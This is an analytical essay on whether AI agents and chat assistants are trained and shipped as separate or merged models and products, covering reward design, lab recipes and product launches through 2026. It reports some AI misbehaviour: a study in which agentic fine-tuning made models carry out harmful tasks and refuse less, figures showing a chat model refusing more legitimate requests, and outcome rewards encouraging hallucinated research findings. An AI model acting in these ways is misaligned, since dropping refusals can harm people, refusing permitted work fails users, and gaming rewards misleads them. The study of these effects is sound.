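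Trainers exclude tool outputs from the loss, the quantity that training reduces. They mark each token, or fragment of text, with a 1 if the model wrote it and a 0 if a tool did, and count only the tokens marked 1. Suppose a run contains 300 tokens from the model and 5,000 from web pages. If all of them counted, the update would mostly train the model to reproduce web pages, and it might learn to make up search results instead of searching. The pages still affect training, because everything the model writes after them depends on them.

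A raw reward is an unreliable guide because some requests are much easier than others. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), one of the algorithms that Sang and colleagues credit with making this training practical, has the model attempt the same request several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If two of eight attempts succeed and each success earns 1, the average is 0.25. Before rescaling, each success scores +0.75 and each failure −0.25.

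Long tasks remain difficult to learn from. If a run contains forty tool calls and fails because of the thirtieth, the other thirty-nine receive the same penalty. These misplaced penalties average out only over many attempts, each of which may take minutes or hours. The environment can also change between attempts. Sang and colleagues point out that a web page may have a new layout or a pop-up on an agent's next visit, so the lessons of an earlier run may no longer apply.

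### A chat reply is a task with one step

If the model answers without calling any tools, T equals 1, the trajectory is just (q, a₁), and the objective becomes

J(θ) = E[R(q, a₁)]

This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that made chat models helpful and polite. People compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. The formula for agents therefore includes chat as its simplest case, and a developer can use the same algorithm to train both abilities in the same model.

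The two uses also need overlapping skills, which favours a single model. An agent needs to explain what it did, and an assistant that looks things up needs to choose good searches. Even a plain conversation is a task with many steps if the user's replies count as observations, although preference training has mostly scored one reply at a time.

Sang and colleagues see a sharper break, arguing that older methods, including the algorithm Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), suit single replies but cannot efficiently train agents over long tasks. This seems to blame the algorithm too much. PPO can train on any reward, including one that arrives at the end of a long task, and researchers used it to train game-playing systems well before chatbots. The complaint about efficiency is fair, but the more lasting difference between chat and agentic training is what the reward measures.

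Suppose a user tells a model, "If it's going to rain this evening, move my 6:30 with Sam to the next dry evening." It is going to rain, and the model makes three attempts. After each attempt, a program checks the calendar and gives a task reward of 1 if the meeting is on the right day. A person who sees only the final message gives a preference score between 0 and 1. The scores here are invented for illustration.

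| Attempt | Task reward | Preference score | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice: checks the forecast and recommends Thursday in a friendly, well-written reply | 0 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Silent work: moves the meeting to Thursday and writes "Done." | 1 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Work with an explanation: moves the meeting, then says what it changed and why | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

Each column averages about 0.67. Under GRPO, the task reward would make the advice much less likely (−0.67) and the other two attempts more likely (+0.33 each). The preference score would reverse the direction for two of the attempts, making the advice slightly more likely (+0.13) and the silent work less likely (−0.37).

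The combined reward favours the explained work (+0.28), discourages the advice (−0.27) and has almost no effect on the silent work (−0.02). For this request, a model trained on both rewards should do better than one trained on either alone.

Now suppose the user asks, "Should I move my 6:30 if it rains?" The best response is advice, and the calendar program has nothing useful to check. In principle, a single model can still handle both kinds of request, because it can learn to act when asked to act and to advise when asked for advice. A developer can also add a line to the prompt that identifies which product the user has opened.

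The argument for separate tuning has to rest on spillover, where training for one use changes how the model behaves in the other. Neural networks generalise, so thousands of rewards for finished jobs may make a model too quick to act, for example by moving a meeting when the user only wanted an opinion. Training for pleasant replies may have the reverse effect and lead a model to stop halfway through a long job and write a summary. The size of these effects has to be measured by experiment.

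### What happens when developers mix the two

Some of the most detailed public training recipes come from Chinese developers who also publish their models' weights. The technical report for Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 (2025) describes training three specialist models, one each for reasoning, agentic tasks and general chat, and then distilling them into a single model by training it on their outputs.

DeepSeek's report on its V3.2 model, also from 2025, describes a similar method with more specialists. They all started from the same base model and covered writing, general questions and six other areas, three of them agentic (coding, search and general tool-based tasks). DeepSeek found that the distilled model performed only slightly worse than the specialists, and that further reinforcement learning practically closed the gap. This training combined rewards for reasoning, agentic work and human preferences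 in one stage, because a model trained on them one after another tends to lose earlier skills as it learns later ones.

Moonshot handled the difference in rewards more directly when it trained K2. The model earned a reward for correct answers on tasks where the answers could be checked. For open-ended work such as creative writing, it compared its own outputs against written criteria, and those judgements determined the reward.

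In the GLM and DeepSeek recipes, the specialists exist only during training, and customers receive one model, so agents and assistants share both the underlying model and the tuned version. The recipes also suggest that the two kinds of training interfere with each other, since these developers found it worthwhile to train the abilities separately before combining them. There is better evidence on whether a merged model keeps its agentic skill than on whether it remains pleasant to talk to. DeepSeek compares its merged model with the specialists on benchmark scores, and a model could match all of those scores while becoming a little more curt or more eager to act.

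Agentic training can also weaken a model's refusals. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025), Hahm, Min and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained models on harmless agentic tasks, such as navigating websites and writing code. The models became more likely to carry out harmful tasks and less likely to refuse them, plausibly because every training example showed a model doing what it was told. The researchers could largely reverse this by starting the agent's responses with a short text that steered it towards refusing harmful requests, with little effect on ordinary tasks.

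This is good evidence that spillover happens, but weaker evidence about the leading commercial systems, because the experiment left out examples of refusal and a large developer can include them in the same training run. The problem was also easy to fix, which counts against treating it as a reason to keep two models. An agent can carry out harmful instructions, so it needs refusal training at least as much as a chatbot does.

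Sang and colleagues warn that rewards based on outcomes can also worsen hallucinations in research agents, because a model may earn the reward through a chance association without finding sound evidence. They add that a research report has no answer key, so developers have to reward qualities that require judgement, such as insight and critical analysis. For this kind of work, the reward for an agent begins to resemble the reward for a chat reply, which weakens one reason for tuning them separately.

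### OpenAI's Codex models

OpenAI has alternated between separate and merged versions of its models. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to send each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, and OpenAI said in the *GPT-5 System Card* that it planned to combine the two. A month later, it added a separate version for agentic work.

That version, GPT-5-Codex, came out on 15 September 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) describes it as a version of GPT-5 "further optimized for agentic coding", with training focused on real software engineering. VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils new model GPT-5-Codex optimized for agentic coding* contrasts it with the general-purpose GPT-5 and cites OpenAI's report that it could work independently on large tasks for more than seven hours. OpenAI therefore used differently tuned versions of the same underlying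 model for chat and agentic work.

GPT-5.2-Codex followed on 18 December, with the same relationship to GPT-5.2. Besides context compaction, OpenAI listed improvements in large code changes, cybersecurity and work in Windows. These are specialised skills that few people would miss in everyday conversation.

OpenAI began to merge its coding and general-purpose models on 5 February 2026. Its *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes the new model as 25 per cent faster and as combining GPT-5.2-Codex's coding with GPT-5.2's reasoning and professional knowledge. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new coding model GPT-5.3-Codex helped build itself during training and deployment* reports two results that bear on whether the combination weakened performance. The model scored 64.7 per cent on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, against 38.2 for GPT-5.2-Codex. It matched GPT-5.2 on GDPval, OpenAI's test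 of knowledge work in 44 occupations.

So the merged model improved greatly at computer use without falling behind the general model at office work, though neither test measures conversation. The merged model was also newer, and improvements unrelated to the merger may have offset losses the merger caused.

Four days after GPT-5.3-Codex launched, GitHub (2026) offered it outside Codex, in the Copilot programming assistant. Users of one editor could select it in "chat, ask, edit, agent" modes. A model tuned for agents was evidently good enough at conversation for this purpose, although answering programmers' questions about code is an easy test of conversational ability.

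In March, OpenAI dropped the separate coding version. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* says the new model incorporates the coding capabilities of GPT-5.3-Codex in "a single frontier model", which the company released in ChatGPT, in Codex and to outside developers. heise online's *GPT-5.4* also describes it as combining previously separate lines, and as OpenAI's first general model with a native ability to operate a computer.

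With GPT-5.4, OpenAI merged the Codex line into its main model, at least in capabilities and naming. OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether it had combined the weights, distilled one model into another or trained a new model on both kinds of data. The merger was also incomplete, because OpenAI still had a separate model for quick conversation. In ChatGPT, GPT-5.4 appeared as "GPT-5.4 Thinking", for harder questions. OpenAI had launched the conversational model, GPT-5.3 Instant, only two days earlier, and heise online presents it as a response to complaints that GPT-5.2 was too wordy.

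### Versions for chat only

By July 2026, OpenAI had combined ordinary chat, Codex and Work, its agent for office tasks, in a new desktop app, according to Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026). But on 6 August, OpenAI released a version of its flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for everyday conversation. It made this version available only in the Chat part of ChatGPT and left the version in Work and Codex unchanged.

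In the same release, one model now produced both instant replies and slower, more considered ones for users on the paid Plus and Pro plans, with a slider to set how much it should think. OpenAI wanted higher settings to feel like the same model taking more time, without a change of tone. This emphasis on consistency suggests it had concluded that users disliked switching between models within a conversation, but OpenAI still accepted a switch between conversation and delegated work.

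Most of the changes to the chat version would show up in a preference score: more direct answers, less formatting, detail that suits the question, and a willingness to correct the user. OpenAI also reported that, on an internal set of financial, medical and legal questions, responses with at least one factual error were about 68 per cent less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant. That figure compares the chat version of Sol with an older model, not with the version in Work.

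The pattern continued through the autumn, as the release notes and press reports show:

| Date in 2026 | Work and Codex | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, unchanged | GPT-5.6 Sol, tuned for everyday conversation |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive | no change |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol arrives | no change |
| 7 October | no change | GPT-6 Sol for paying users; GPT-6 Luna for others from the next day |
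| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra arrives | not available |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol arrive | no change |
| 23 November | no change | GPT-6.2 Sol, tuned for everyday conversation |

ChatGPT's agentic products and Chat receive new models on separate schedules. The agentic products received GPT-6 Sol 15 days before Chat did, and GPT-6.2 Sol six days before. Chat users went straight from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2. OpenAI (2026) states that Terra is "available in Work and Codex, not Chat".

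Separate release schedules are weaker evidence of different models than separate versions are. In September OpenAI described GPT-6 Sol and Luna in Work and Codex as "separate from the models available in Chat", which might mean different weights or only a different menu of models. The evidence is better for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol, because OpenAI and the press explicitly describe a version tuned for conversation. Mynavi News reports that the November chat model is based on the GPT-6.2 Sol of 17 November and optimised for everyday dialogue. This suggests a shared model with separately tuned versions, as with GPT-5 and GPT-5-Codex, although the plain name now covers both versions, whereas in 2025 the agentic one had a special name.

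OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* praises the original GPT-6.2 Sol for agentic workflows and for clear, natural writing, and mentions that many employees use it by default for technical and non-technical work. On LifeVal, the company's test of difficult everyday tasks, it scored higher than GPT-6 Astra at about one-seventh of the cost. OpenAI therefore did not seem to think the model was bad at conversation, but a week later it gave Chat a different version. If one model was already good at both uses, OpenAI must have thought the further gain from tuning was worth maintaining two. Even a small gain might be worth it, because a billion people were using ChatGPT every week by OpenAI's count in August.

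The published results for the chat version compare it with GPT-6, its predecessor in Chat. Exame (2026) points out that these results are the company's own figures.

| OpenAI's internal test | GPT-6 in Chat | GPT-6.2 in Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding images | 47.4% | 71.7% |
| Following especially difficult instructions | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Finding hard-to-find information online, highest setting tested | 54.4% | 64.5% |
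| Departing from default behaviour when a user legitimately asks | 60.6% | 48.6% |

The last row comes from Clubic, which drew on OpenAI's evaluation report. In Clubic's example, a user who asks the new model to argue one side of a controversial question is more likely to get the other side's arguments as well. Clubic also notes a slight rise in refusals of legitimate requests. In difficult conversations, the model followed rules for protecting users under 18 much more often, and compliance on emotional dependence rose from 77.1 to 94.3 per cent.

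The drop from 60.6 to 48.6 per cent could come from the new protections, the underlying model or the tuning for chat, because the table compares two generations of the Chat model. If the tuning is responsible, it may have produced a safer and more attentive companion that is less willing to be told how to behave. The same unwillingness in an agent might be a nuisance to a programmer who has good reason to override a default. Separating the causes would take scores for the Chat and Work versions of GPT-6.2 Sol on the same tests. Outside results do not provide this comparison either, since unwire.hk's *ChatGPT 對話分頁換上 GPT-6.2 Sol 付費先用 舊模型 12 月 23 日退役* (2026) reports that the research firm Artificial Analysis gave 57 points to the version for developers and did not rate the one in Chat.

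The chat versions are also fairly agentic. The new version did better on the online search test, which requires a model to look for obscure facts, usually over many searches. According to Exame, it can also offer to alert a shopper when a price drops, though the offer alone does not start the monitoring. OpenAI has apparently tuned this version for a conversational style that includes some agentic behaviour.

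The division nearly disappears in Chat's most expensive setting, "Pro". OpenAI was already using GPT-6 Astra for Pro when GPT-6 Sol reached Chat in October, and the same named model powers "dots", agents that work continuously between conversations. An update on 16 October improved Pro's use of tools and let it run several agents in parallel on parts of a task, all inside the chat tab. The special tuning is therefore concentrated on the cheaper, heavily used models. That would make sense if people who pay for Pro mostly use Chat for long, difficult jobs, but OpenAI has not given this reason.

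OpenAI also treats the versions as one model in some respects. For example, unwire.hk reports that OpenAI will remove GPT-5.6 Sol from Chat, Work and Codex on the same day, 23 December. The company's record since 2025 gives little reason to think any arrangement is final. It made a separate agentic version, merged it into the main model within six months, and made a separate chat version five months after that. It could afford to reverse each step because additional tuning costs far less than training a new model from scratch.

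### Anthropic and Google

Judging by its model names, Anthropic seems to use a single version for both chat and agentic work. Customers can generally choose the same Claude model in the chat application and in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and outside developers can build chat assistants or agents on it. The Computer Use feature also began as an ability of the general Claude model. This looks like absorption at the level of both the model and the tuned version.

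Google uses its general Gemini models for both its assistant and many agents, but in October 2025 it also released Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a model built on Gemini 2.5 Pro for operating web browsers and other interfaces. Like GPT-5-Codex, it was a general model tuned for one kind of agentic work.

It is unknown whether either company uses exactly one set of weights across its products. Neither a shared name, as GPT-5.6 Sol shows, nor a difference in behaviour settles the question. The harness adds its own instructions, tools and limits on how long the model may think, and any of these can change the tone of a reply. A customer who finds Claude terser in Claude Code than in the chat application cannot tell whether Anthropic has changed the weights or only the prompt.

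## What the record of product launches and mergers shows

Product launches are the most public evidence on whether agents are staying separate, because customers can see which app they have to open and what they have to click, but cannot inspect a model's weights. The evidence is thin, though. Nearly all of it comes from OpenAI and Anthropic since early 2025, and much of it consists of the companies' own announcements, which are reliable on dates and features but less so on motives.

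The table shows where each product started (in its own app or website, in a mode that users select in the assistant's app, or in the ordinary conversation) and how far it had moved by early December 2026. It includes Claude Design, a tool for making visual documents, for comparison.

| Product | Launch | Starting place | Later move | Months to the move | What stayed apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
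| Operator (uses websites) | January 2025 | own site | mode in ChatGPT, 17 July 2025 | 6 | users still had to select the agent |
| Deep research (writes reports) | February 2025 | mode in ChatGPT | also a tool in Work and Codex, September 2026 | – | its own limits in Chat |
| Claude Code (programming) | February 2025 | own program | also a mode in Claude's app | – | never merged with chat |
| Atlas (web browser with an agent) | October 2025 | own app | OpenAI announced its closure on 9 July 2026 and moved its functions to ChatGPT | 9 | a Chrome extension |
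| Cowork (office tasks) | 12 January 2026 | mode in Claude's desktop app | ordinary conversation, 16 September 2026 | 8 | Team and Enterprise accounts that have not switched |
| Codex app (programming) | February 2026 | own app | view in ChatGPT's desktop app, 9 July 2026 | 5 | its own view and history |
| Claude Design | 17 April 2026 | own product | ordinary conversation, 16 September 2026 | 5 | – |
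| ChatGPT Work (office tasks) | 9 July 2026 | mode in ChatGPT | planned merger with Chat, November 2026 | – | still a mode for most users |
| Muse (Meta's personal agent) | September 2026 | own app | none | – | everything |
| Dots (always-on agents) | 29 September 2026 | named agents inside ChatGPT | none | – | own profile and cloud computer |
| Claude Duet (always-on agent) | 21 October 2026 | own app | none | – | everything except the subscription |

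Five of these products moved from where they first launched, each after five to nine months. The usual move so far has been from a separate app to a separate mode. Cowork is the only agent among them that has become available in ordinary conversations, and Anthropic is still rolling out that version.

### Operator, deep research and Atlas

Operator clicked through websites in a remote browser, while deep research produced reports. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches powerful ChatGPT agent that automates complex tasks* reports that Operator could not analyse data and deep research could not interact with websites. A user planning a trip could get a careful comparison of hotels from deep research and book one through Operator, but had to copy the result from one to the other.

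ChatGPT agent, launched on 17 July 2025 (MacRumors, *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Can Complete Tasks For You*, 2025), closed that gap. It had a visual browser, a text browser and a terminal for running commands, and chose among them itself. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer*, OpenAI presented it as a merger of the two earlier agents. The benefit came from letting one agent use both sets of tools. That is a good reason to merge agents with each other, but little evidence on whether to merge them with chat. Users still had to switch the agent on.

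Deep research was an option inside ChatGPT from the start, but it has remained a distinct feature. In September 2026, nineteen months after its launch, OpenAI (2026) added it to Work and Codex, where a user starts it by typing its name or explicitly asking for deep research. Its limits in Chat stayed the same.

Three months after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI took the opposite approach and released Atlas, a separate browser with ChatGPT built in. Automated tasks in its agent mode tended to stop after a few minutes, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI announced that it would wind Atlas down, and offered a Chrome extension and a browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app instead. Atlas is weak evidence either way, because a browser has reasons to be a separate app that are unrelated to agents, and it could have failed because most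 people already have a browser.

### ChatGPT Work and the July protest

By March 2026 OpenAI planned to combine ChatGPT, Codex and its browser in one desktop "superapp", according to bzh.life's *OpenAI планує зібрати свої сервіси в одному «суперзастосунку»*, which relays a Reuters report. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications, wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI had spread its efforts across too many apps and underlying systems, which slowed it down and made it harder to keep up quality. The memo is better evidence of motive than a launch post, since she wrote it for staff. Her argument concerns OpenAI's engineering workload, and would apply just as well if none of the apps had been agents.

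OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (9 July 2026) introduces ChatGPT Work, an agent that makes spreadsheets, slides and documents from a user's files and connected apps, and can work on a project for hours. OpenAI built it on Codex technology. By then, more than 5 million people were using Codex every week, over a million of them for work outside software development. Anthropic's Cowork had a similar origin. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) reports that it emerged after users repurposed Claude Code, a programming tool, for nontechnical tasks.

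Both companies built their general office agent from a specialised one after customers had found wider uses for it themselves. A company can develop an ability in a separate product before adding it to an assistant.

In the July launch, OpenAI moved the assistant into the agent's app on the desktop, rather than the reverse. People who updated the Codex app received the new ChatGPT app, while OpenAI renamed the existing ChatGPT app "ChatGPT Classic".

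Many users hated the new ChatGPT desktop app. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI tweaks chat access in the ChatGPT app for Mac* explains that the app had a prominent menu for switching between Codex and Work, while a less prominent button opened ordinary chat in a floating window, without access to past conversations or Projects (folders of related chats). Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Starts Cleaning Up the Utter Mess It Made of ChatGPT* (2026) compared hiding chat in an app called ChatGPT to removing text editing from TextEdit, Apple's basic text editor. The engineering lead, Thibault Sottiaux, acknowledged the criticism the next day. About a week after the launch, OpenAI restored history and Projects to the sidebar and put a switch between Chat and Work at the top of the window. Digital Trends' *OpenAI patches ChatGPT desktop after user backlash over its recent redesign* (2026) adds that chat and Work history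 now synchronised across devices.

The protest is good evidence that people who use an assistant for conversation will object if an agent gets in the way, and that OpenAI could not treat chat as a minor function of a work tool, but it is poor evidence that they want agents kept in a different product. One user in *Chat mode missing in the new ChatGPT macOS app (26.707.31428)* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, wrote "I am not opposed to Work or Codex" and objected to losing an app and a way of working. Some of the anger was unrelated to agents, because the new app was much larger than the old one and no longer a native Mac program. Forum posts also can't show how many people were content or had not noticed the change.

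OpenAI's fix made the division clearer within one app. *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app* describes the new layout, in which Chat and Work conversations appear in one list and a user can start either kind from the same project. Codex has its own view and history. Users cannot select it on the web or on a phone, though they can reach some of their desktop sessions remotely.

Four months later OpenAI planned to remove the division between Chat and Work as well. Business Today's *OpenAI plans to bring ChatGPT’s Work capabilities into regular chat* describes an email telling users they could ask the combined version for a website, a presentation or a task on the web, and guide the assistant as it worked. Selected users would get it first, and OpenAI gave no date for everyone else. Codex would remain separate but share a usage allowance with ChatGPT from December.

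The merger does not seem to have been complete by early December. When OpenAI extended dots to more subscribers on the 2nd, it still referred to tasks that a dot starts "in Codex or ChatGPT Work". This is weak evidence, because a product's name can outlast its separate button, as Cowork's has. The plan also fits poorly with OpenAI's practice of tuning a version of its model for Chat alone. A combined product would need either one version for both uses or a way to switch between versions during a conversation, and OpenAI has not said which it intends.

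### How Cowork became part of Claude

Before the merger, Anthropic's guide for customers, *Choosing between Claude Cowork or Chat*, described Chat as a conversation that the user steers turn by turn and Cowork as delegation, where the user gives a goal and comes back to a finished result. The distinction is sensible, but a person often doesn't know at the start which one a task will need. Someone may ask what a contract clause means and, after reading the answer, want the same clause checked in forty other contracts.

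Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) show that the two products came together in stages:

- On 12 January Cowork opened as a preview on Macs for the expensive Max plan, and four days later for the cheaper Pro plan.
- On 9 April it became generally available on Mac and Windows.
- On 7 July it reached the web and phones, and began to share a home screen, projects and saved documents with Chat.
- On 25 August the two began to share a memory.
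- On 16 September users no longer had to choose a mode.

The table's figure of eight months therefore depends on which stage counts as the merger. *Anthropic gets closer to an AI super app* (Heath, 2026) already described Cowork in July as merging with the chatbot interface. Counting that stage as the merger would make the figure six months.

Anthropic's stated reason for the merger is that people who used both products found that "the frustrating part was deciding where a task belonged", and that work started in one didn't carry over to the other (announcement quoted in Hall, 2026, *Anthropic merging Claude Cowork with chat*). This explanation is plausible, and one would expect the same complaint from users of Operator and deep research. But Anthropic has published no figures on how often people chose the wrong product or whether they were more satisfied after the merger.

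According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork*, every conversation now starts as a chat. If a task requires work on files, the system uses Cowork's abilities, with permission to read, edit and create files that the user has selected. To reach another service, it first tries a direct connection, then a browser, and controls the user's screen only as a last resort. Anthropic's description leaves open whether the model itself decides when to use Cowork's abilities, as it does when it picks a tool, or whether a separate program sorts requests beforehand, as the router in GPT-5 did.

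Since the merger, users can no longer be certain that a chat will remain a chat. Before, users who chose Cowork were telling the system that the task was worth a long run and that it could access files. Now the system has to infer this from the wording of a request, and it can mistake a simple question for a long task or the reverse. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic merges its chat and agentic products into one AI assistant*, points out that simple questions could become more expensive to answer if they trigger agentic processes by default. Anthropic keeps some of the old protection by having the assistant ask before it acts, unless the user relaxes that setting.

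Companies may have valued keeping the products separate more than individuals did. In April, Anthropic had let administrators on its Enterprise plan turn on Cowork for some teams and not others, which is simple when Cowork is a distinct product. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* says that Team and Enterprise accounts get the merged version only if someone has turned it on.

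Claude Code remains separate "for now", according to Nolan, and Hall describes Claude as going from three modes to two, Chat and Code. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* notes that the shared memory also excludes Claude Code. The separation isn't total, because paid plans cover both modes and users can ask for designs or documents from inside Claude Code. But by November 2026 Claude Code had been separate for more than twenty months, over twice as long as any product in the table that eventually merged.

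The separation seems to come from how programmers work. They use terminals and code editors, keep their projects in repositories (stores of code with a record of every change), and want to inspect those changes line by line. An ordinary chat window is poorly suited to this work. OpenAI has also kept Codex separate, with its own view and history inside an app that the company otherwise worked hard to unify.

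### Dots, Duet and Muse

While merging their office agents into chat, both companies also launched a new type of agent. Dots, which OpenAI introduced on 29 September 2026, run continuously instead of waiting for a request. Each has a name and its own computer in the cloud. When a dot has no task, it does "proactive research" through read-only connections, and the user sets rules for which actions it may take alone (Digital Trends, 2026). A dot would watch the evening forecast for the cyclist by default, without needing permission.

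A test by the journalist Casey Newton gives a better idea of the product than the launch examples. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), which summarises his article in Platformer, reports that his dot declined a radio invitation that conflicted with his schedule and drafted an email to a lawyer about a holiday policy. To help with an insurance broker's form, it found the lease, searched city websites and checked budget documents. Newton was impressed, but said his testing was limited.

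OpenAI first offered dots on its most expensive individual plan and one business plan. On 2 December it extended them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide, and to Europe for the first time. By then users could reach a dot in ChatGPT or Slack, or call it from a car, and OpenAI said each dot would soon have its own email address. Dots were becoming available to more ChatGPT subscribers and in more places outside the ChatGPT app. An agent with its own email address is hard to place on a scale from "separate app" to "ordinary conversation".

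Dots also pass work to OpenAI's older agents. Conversations with a dot have no usage limits, but any task it starts in Codex or Work counts towards the user's allowance. Drexler expected something close to this when he wrote that some services would coordinate others, although here the coordinator is the product that has a name and a cartoon face.

Anthropic followed on 21 October with Claude Duet, five weeks after it merged Cowork with chat. Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots* describes a daily briefing drawn from the user's connected apps and an agent that works in the background on its own virtual machine. Duet checks those apps every few hours because constant checking would use up the plan's limits. Although Duet is a separate product, it runs on Opus 5.5, which is also available in Claude. The preview had a waiting list and was open only to American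 subscribers. According to CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app*, the company acknowledged that Duet can misjudge what is urgent.

CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that Meta's Muse, which books travel and manages email, came out less than a month before dots and went to the top of Apple's App Store. Meta already had an assistant, Meta AI, but Mark Zuckerberg promoted Muse as a peer of Instagram and WhatsApp. Unlike dots, Muse is free, and Meta plans to earn money by taking a cut of transactions. That gives Meta a commercial rather than technical reason to keep Muse separate, because a product that earns money from purchases benefits from being where people shop.

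Google has a competing agent called Gemini Spark, and xAI has Grok Bots. Google launched its own Deep Research inside the Gemini assistant in December 2024, so it was part of the assistant from the start. Neither company has yet provided a clear example of an agent that began as a separate product and later merged into an assistant.

### Does each new kind of agent start apart?

These dates suggest a cycle in which a company launches a new kind of agent separately, then merges it into the assistant once people are used to it, while a more autonomous kind starts as a separate product. If this is right, each agent would be absorbed into an assistant, but there would always be a newer one that was still separate.

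Cowork and Duet fit the pattern best. Anthropic merged Cowork, which handles tasks that a user delegates, with chat five weeks before it released Duet, an agent that finds tasks by itself. In Chan and colleagues' terms, Duet mainly increases underspecification, because it has to work out what would be useful as well as how to do it. The fit is imperfect because Cowork began as a mode in Claude's desktop app, so it was never fully separate from the assistant.

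OpenAI's version is less clear-cut. Dots appeared about five weeks before reports of the plan to merge Work with Chat, but Work had started inside ChatGPT, and users also reach dots there. Dots are also a smaller step in autonomy than the marketing suggests, because Work could already run on a schedule, respond to an event such as a new message, or monitor something for changes. Dots mostly add the ability to decide on their own what deserves attention.

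Autonomy does not explain well which earlier agents launched as separate products. After Operator became part of ChatGPT, OpenAI's next separate product was Atlas, whose agent stopped after a few minutes without finishing its task. OpenAI's workspace agents, which teams build and share, went straight into ChatGPT, though they were at least as autonomous as Cowork. Neowin's *OpenAI launches autonomous Workspace Agents in ChatGPT* describes them as running in the cloud while the user is away and responding to requests in Slack.

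Coding agents are the most serious counterexample. Anthropic says that Cowork uses the same agentic approach as Claude Code, but it merged Cowork with chat after eight months and has kept Claude Code separate for more than twenty. A difference in customers could explain this more easily than a difference in autonomy.

That leaves one case that fits fairly well and one that fits loosely, and they are not independent. Muse came first, dots followed within a month, and Duet came about three weeks after dots. Anthropic merged its chat and office agent in September, and OpenAI announced a similar plan in November. Because the two companies copy each other's products, their cases are closer to one observation than two. It is also too early to say that dots and Duet have stayed separate. If they took as long as the earlier products to move into an assistant, that would happen between about March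 and July 2027.

Ordinary commercial motives would produce much the same sequence. New agents are expensive to run, so a company has reason to offer them first to the customers who pay most. Cowork started on Anthropic's Max plan and dots on OpenAI's Pro plan, and both reached cheaper plans later. A named product also attracts more attention than a new feature in an existing product. Claude Tag is an agent that colleagues can summon in Slack. Cat Wu, who runs product for Claude Code and Cowork, said that "a lot of the capabilities did exist" before it, but that being able to tag it like a coworker was powerful (Quartz, 2026). Claude Tag replaced Anthropic's existing assistant app in Slack.

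Once a product has found its users, the incentives favour merging. Nolan mentions a more direct relationship with customers, more time spent in one product, the ease of bundling premium features into a subscription, and businesses' wish to control their employees' use of AI in one place. Simo also complained about maintaining too many apps. A company could therefore launch products separately and later merge them without considering how autonomous any of them were.

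Claude Design is a rough test of these explanations. It works with the user to make slides, prototypes and one-page documents, and it was no more autonomous than Cowork, which came out earlier. If companies keep products separate because they are unusually autonomous, Design should have started inside Claude. Instead, Anthropic launched it separately and merged it five months later, on the same day it merged Cowork.

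Caution about autonomy may still add to the delay. A waiting list and a separate app limit the damage if Duet sends the wrong email, and a design tool doesn't need that protection. But it's impossible to tell from the dates alone how much of the delay comes from caution and how much from selling, because both lead a company to start with a small group of paying customers and then expand.

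## How people use chat and agents, and what each costs

Merging an agent with an assistant changes what people click, but they may keep asking for the same things. If most requests are short questions, the company still has to answer them quickly and cheaply, whatever else its product can do. Usage logs give some idea of how people split their requests between conversation and delegated work, and token prices show roughly what each costs.

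### Asking, doing and expressing

The best-known study of ChatGPT use is a 2025 paper by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, from OpenAI and the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation. They used an automated classifier to sort messages into "asking", "doing" and "expressing". Asking made up nearly half of the prompts, a larger share than doing, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026).

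The classes describe what the user wants, not how the system responds, so "doing" covers much more than agentic behaviour. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which uses the same three classes, defines asking as seeking information or advice. Doing means requesting that ChatGPT perform a task, such as making an email more formal or drafting a report, and expressing is neither. Rewriting an email counts as doing, though a model can finish it in one reply without tools. The cyclist's question about rain would still count as asking if the model ran ten searches before replying.

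They are still useful evidence about demand, and the large amount of asking is evidence against Branwen's premise that advice is only a substitute for an outcome. However, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which applies the classifier to conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, finds that doing makes up a larger share of work-related conversations than of other conversations. Demand for agents will therefore probably come more from workplaces than from people's private lives.

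### Few users, many tokens

Johnston and colleagues, all OpenAI employees or contractors, compared ChatGPT, an assistant, with Codex, an agent. In the week before 11 June 2026, 60.3 per cent of Codex turns and 21.9 per cent of ChatGPT turns used at least one external tool. The researchers warn that tool use is an imperfect sign of agency, since a single look-up can be part of an ordinary conversation. Even so, the two products clearly overlap in use as well as in design.

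How far agents have spread depends heavily on whether one counts people or tokens:

| Group, June 2026 | Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individual subscribers and free users | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Users on business plans | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | almost all | 99.8% |

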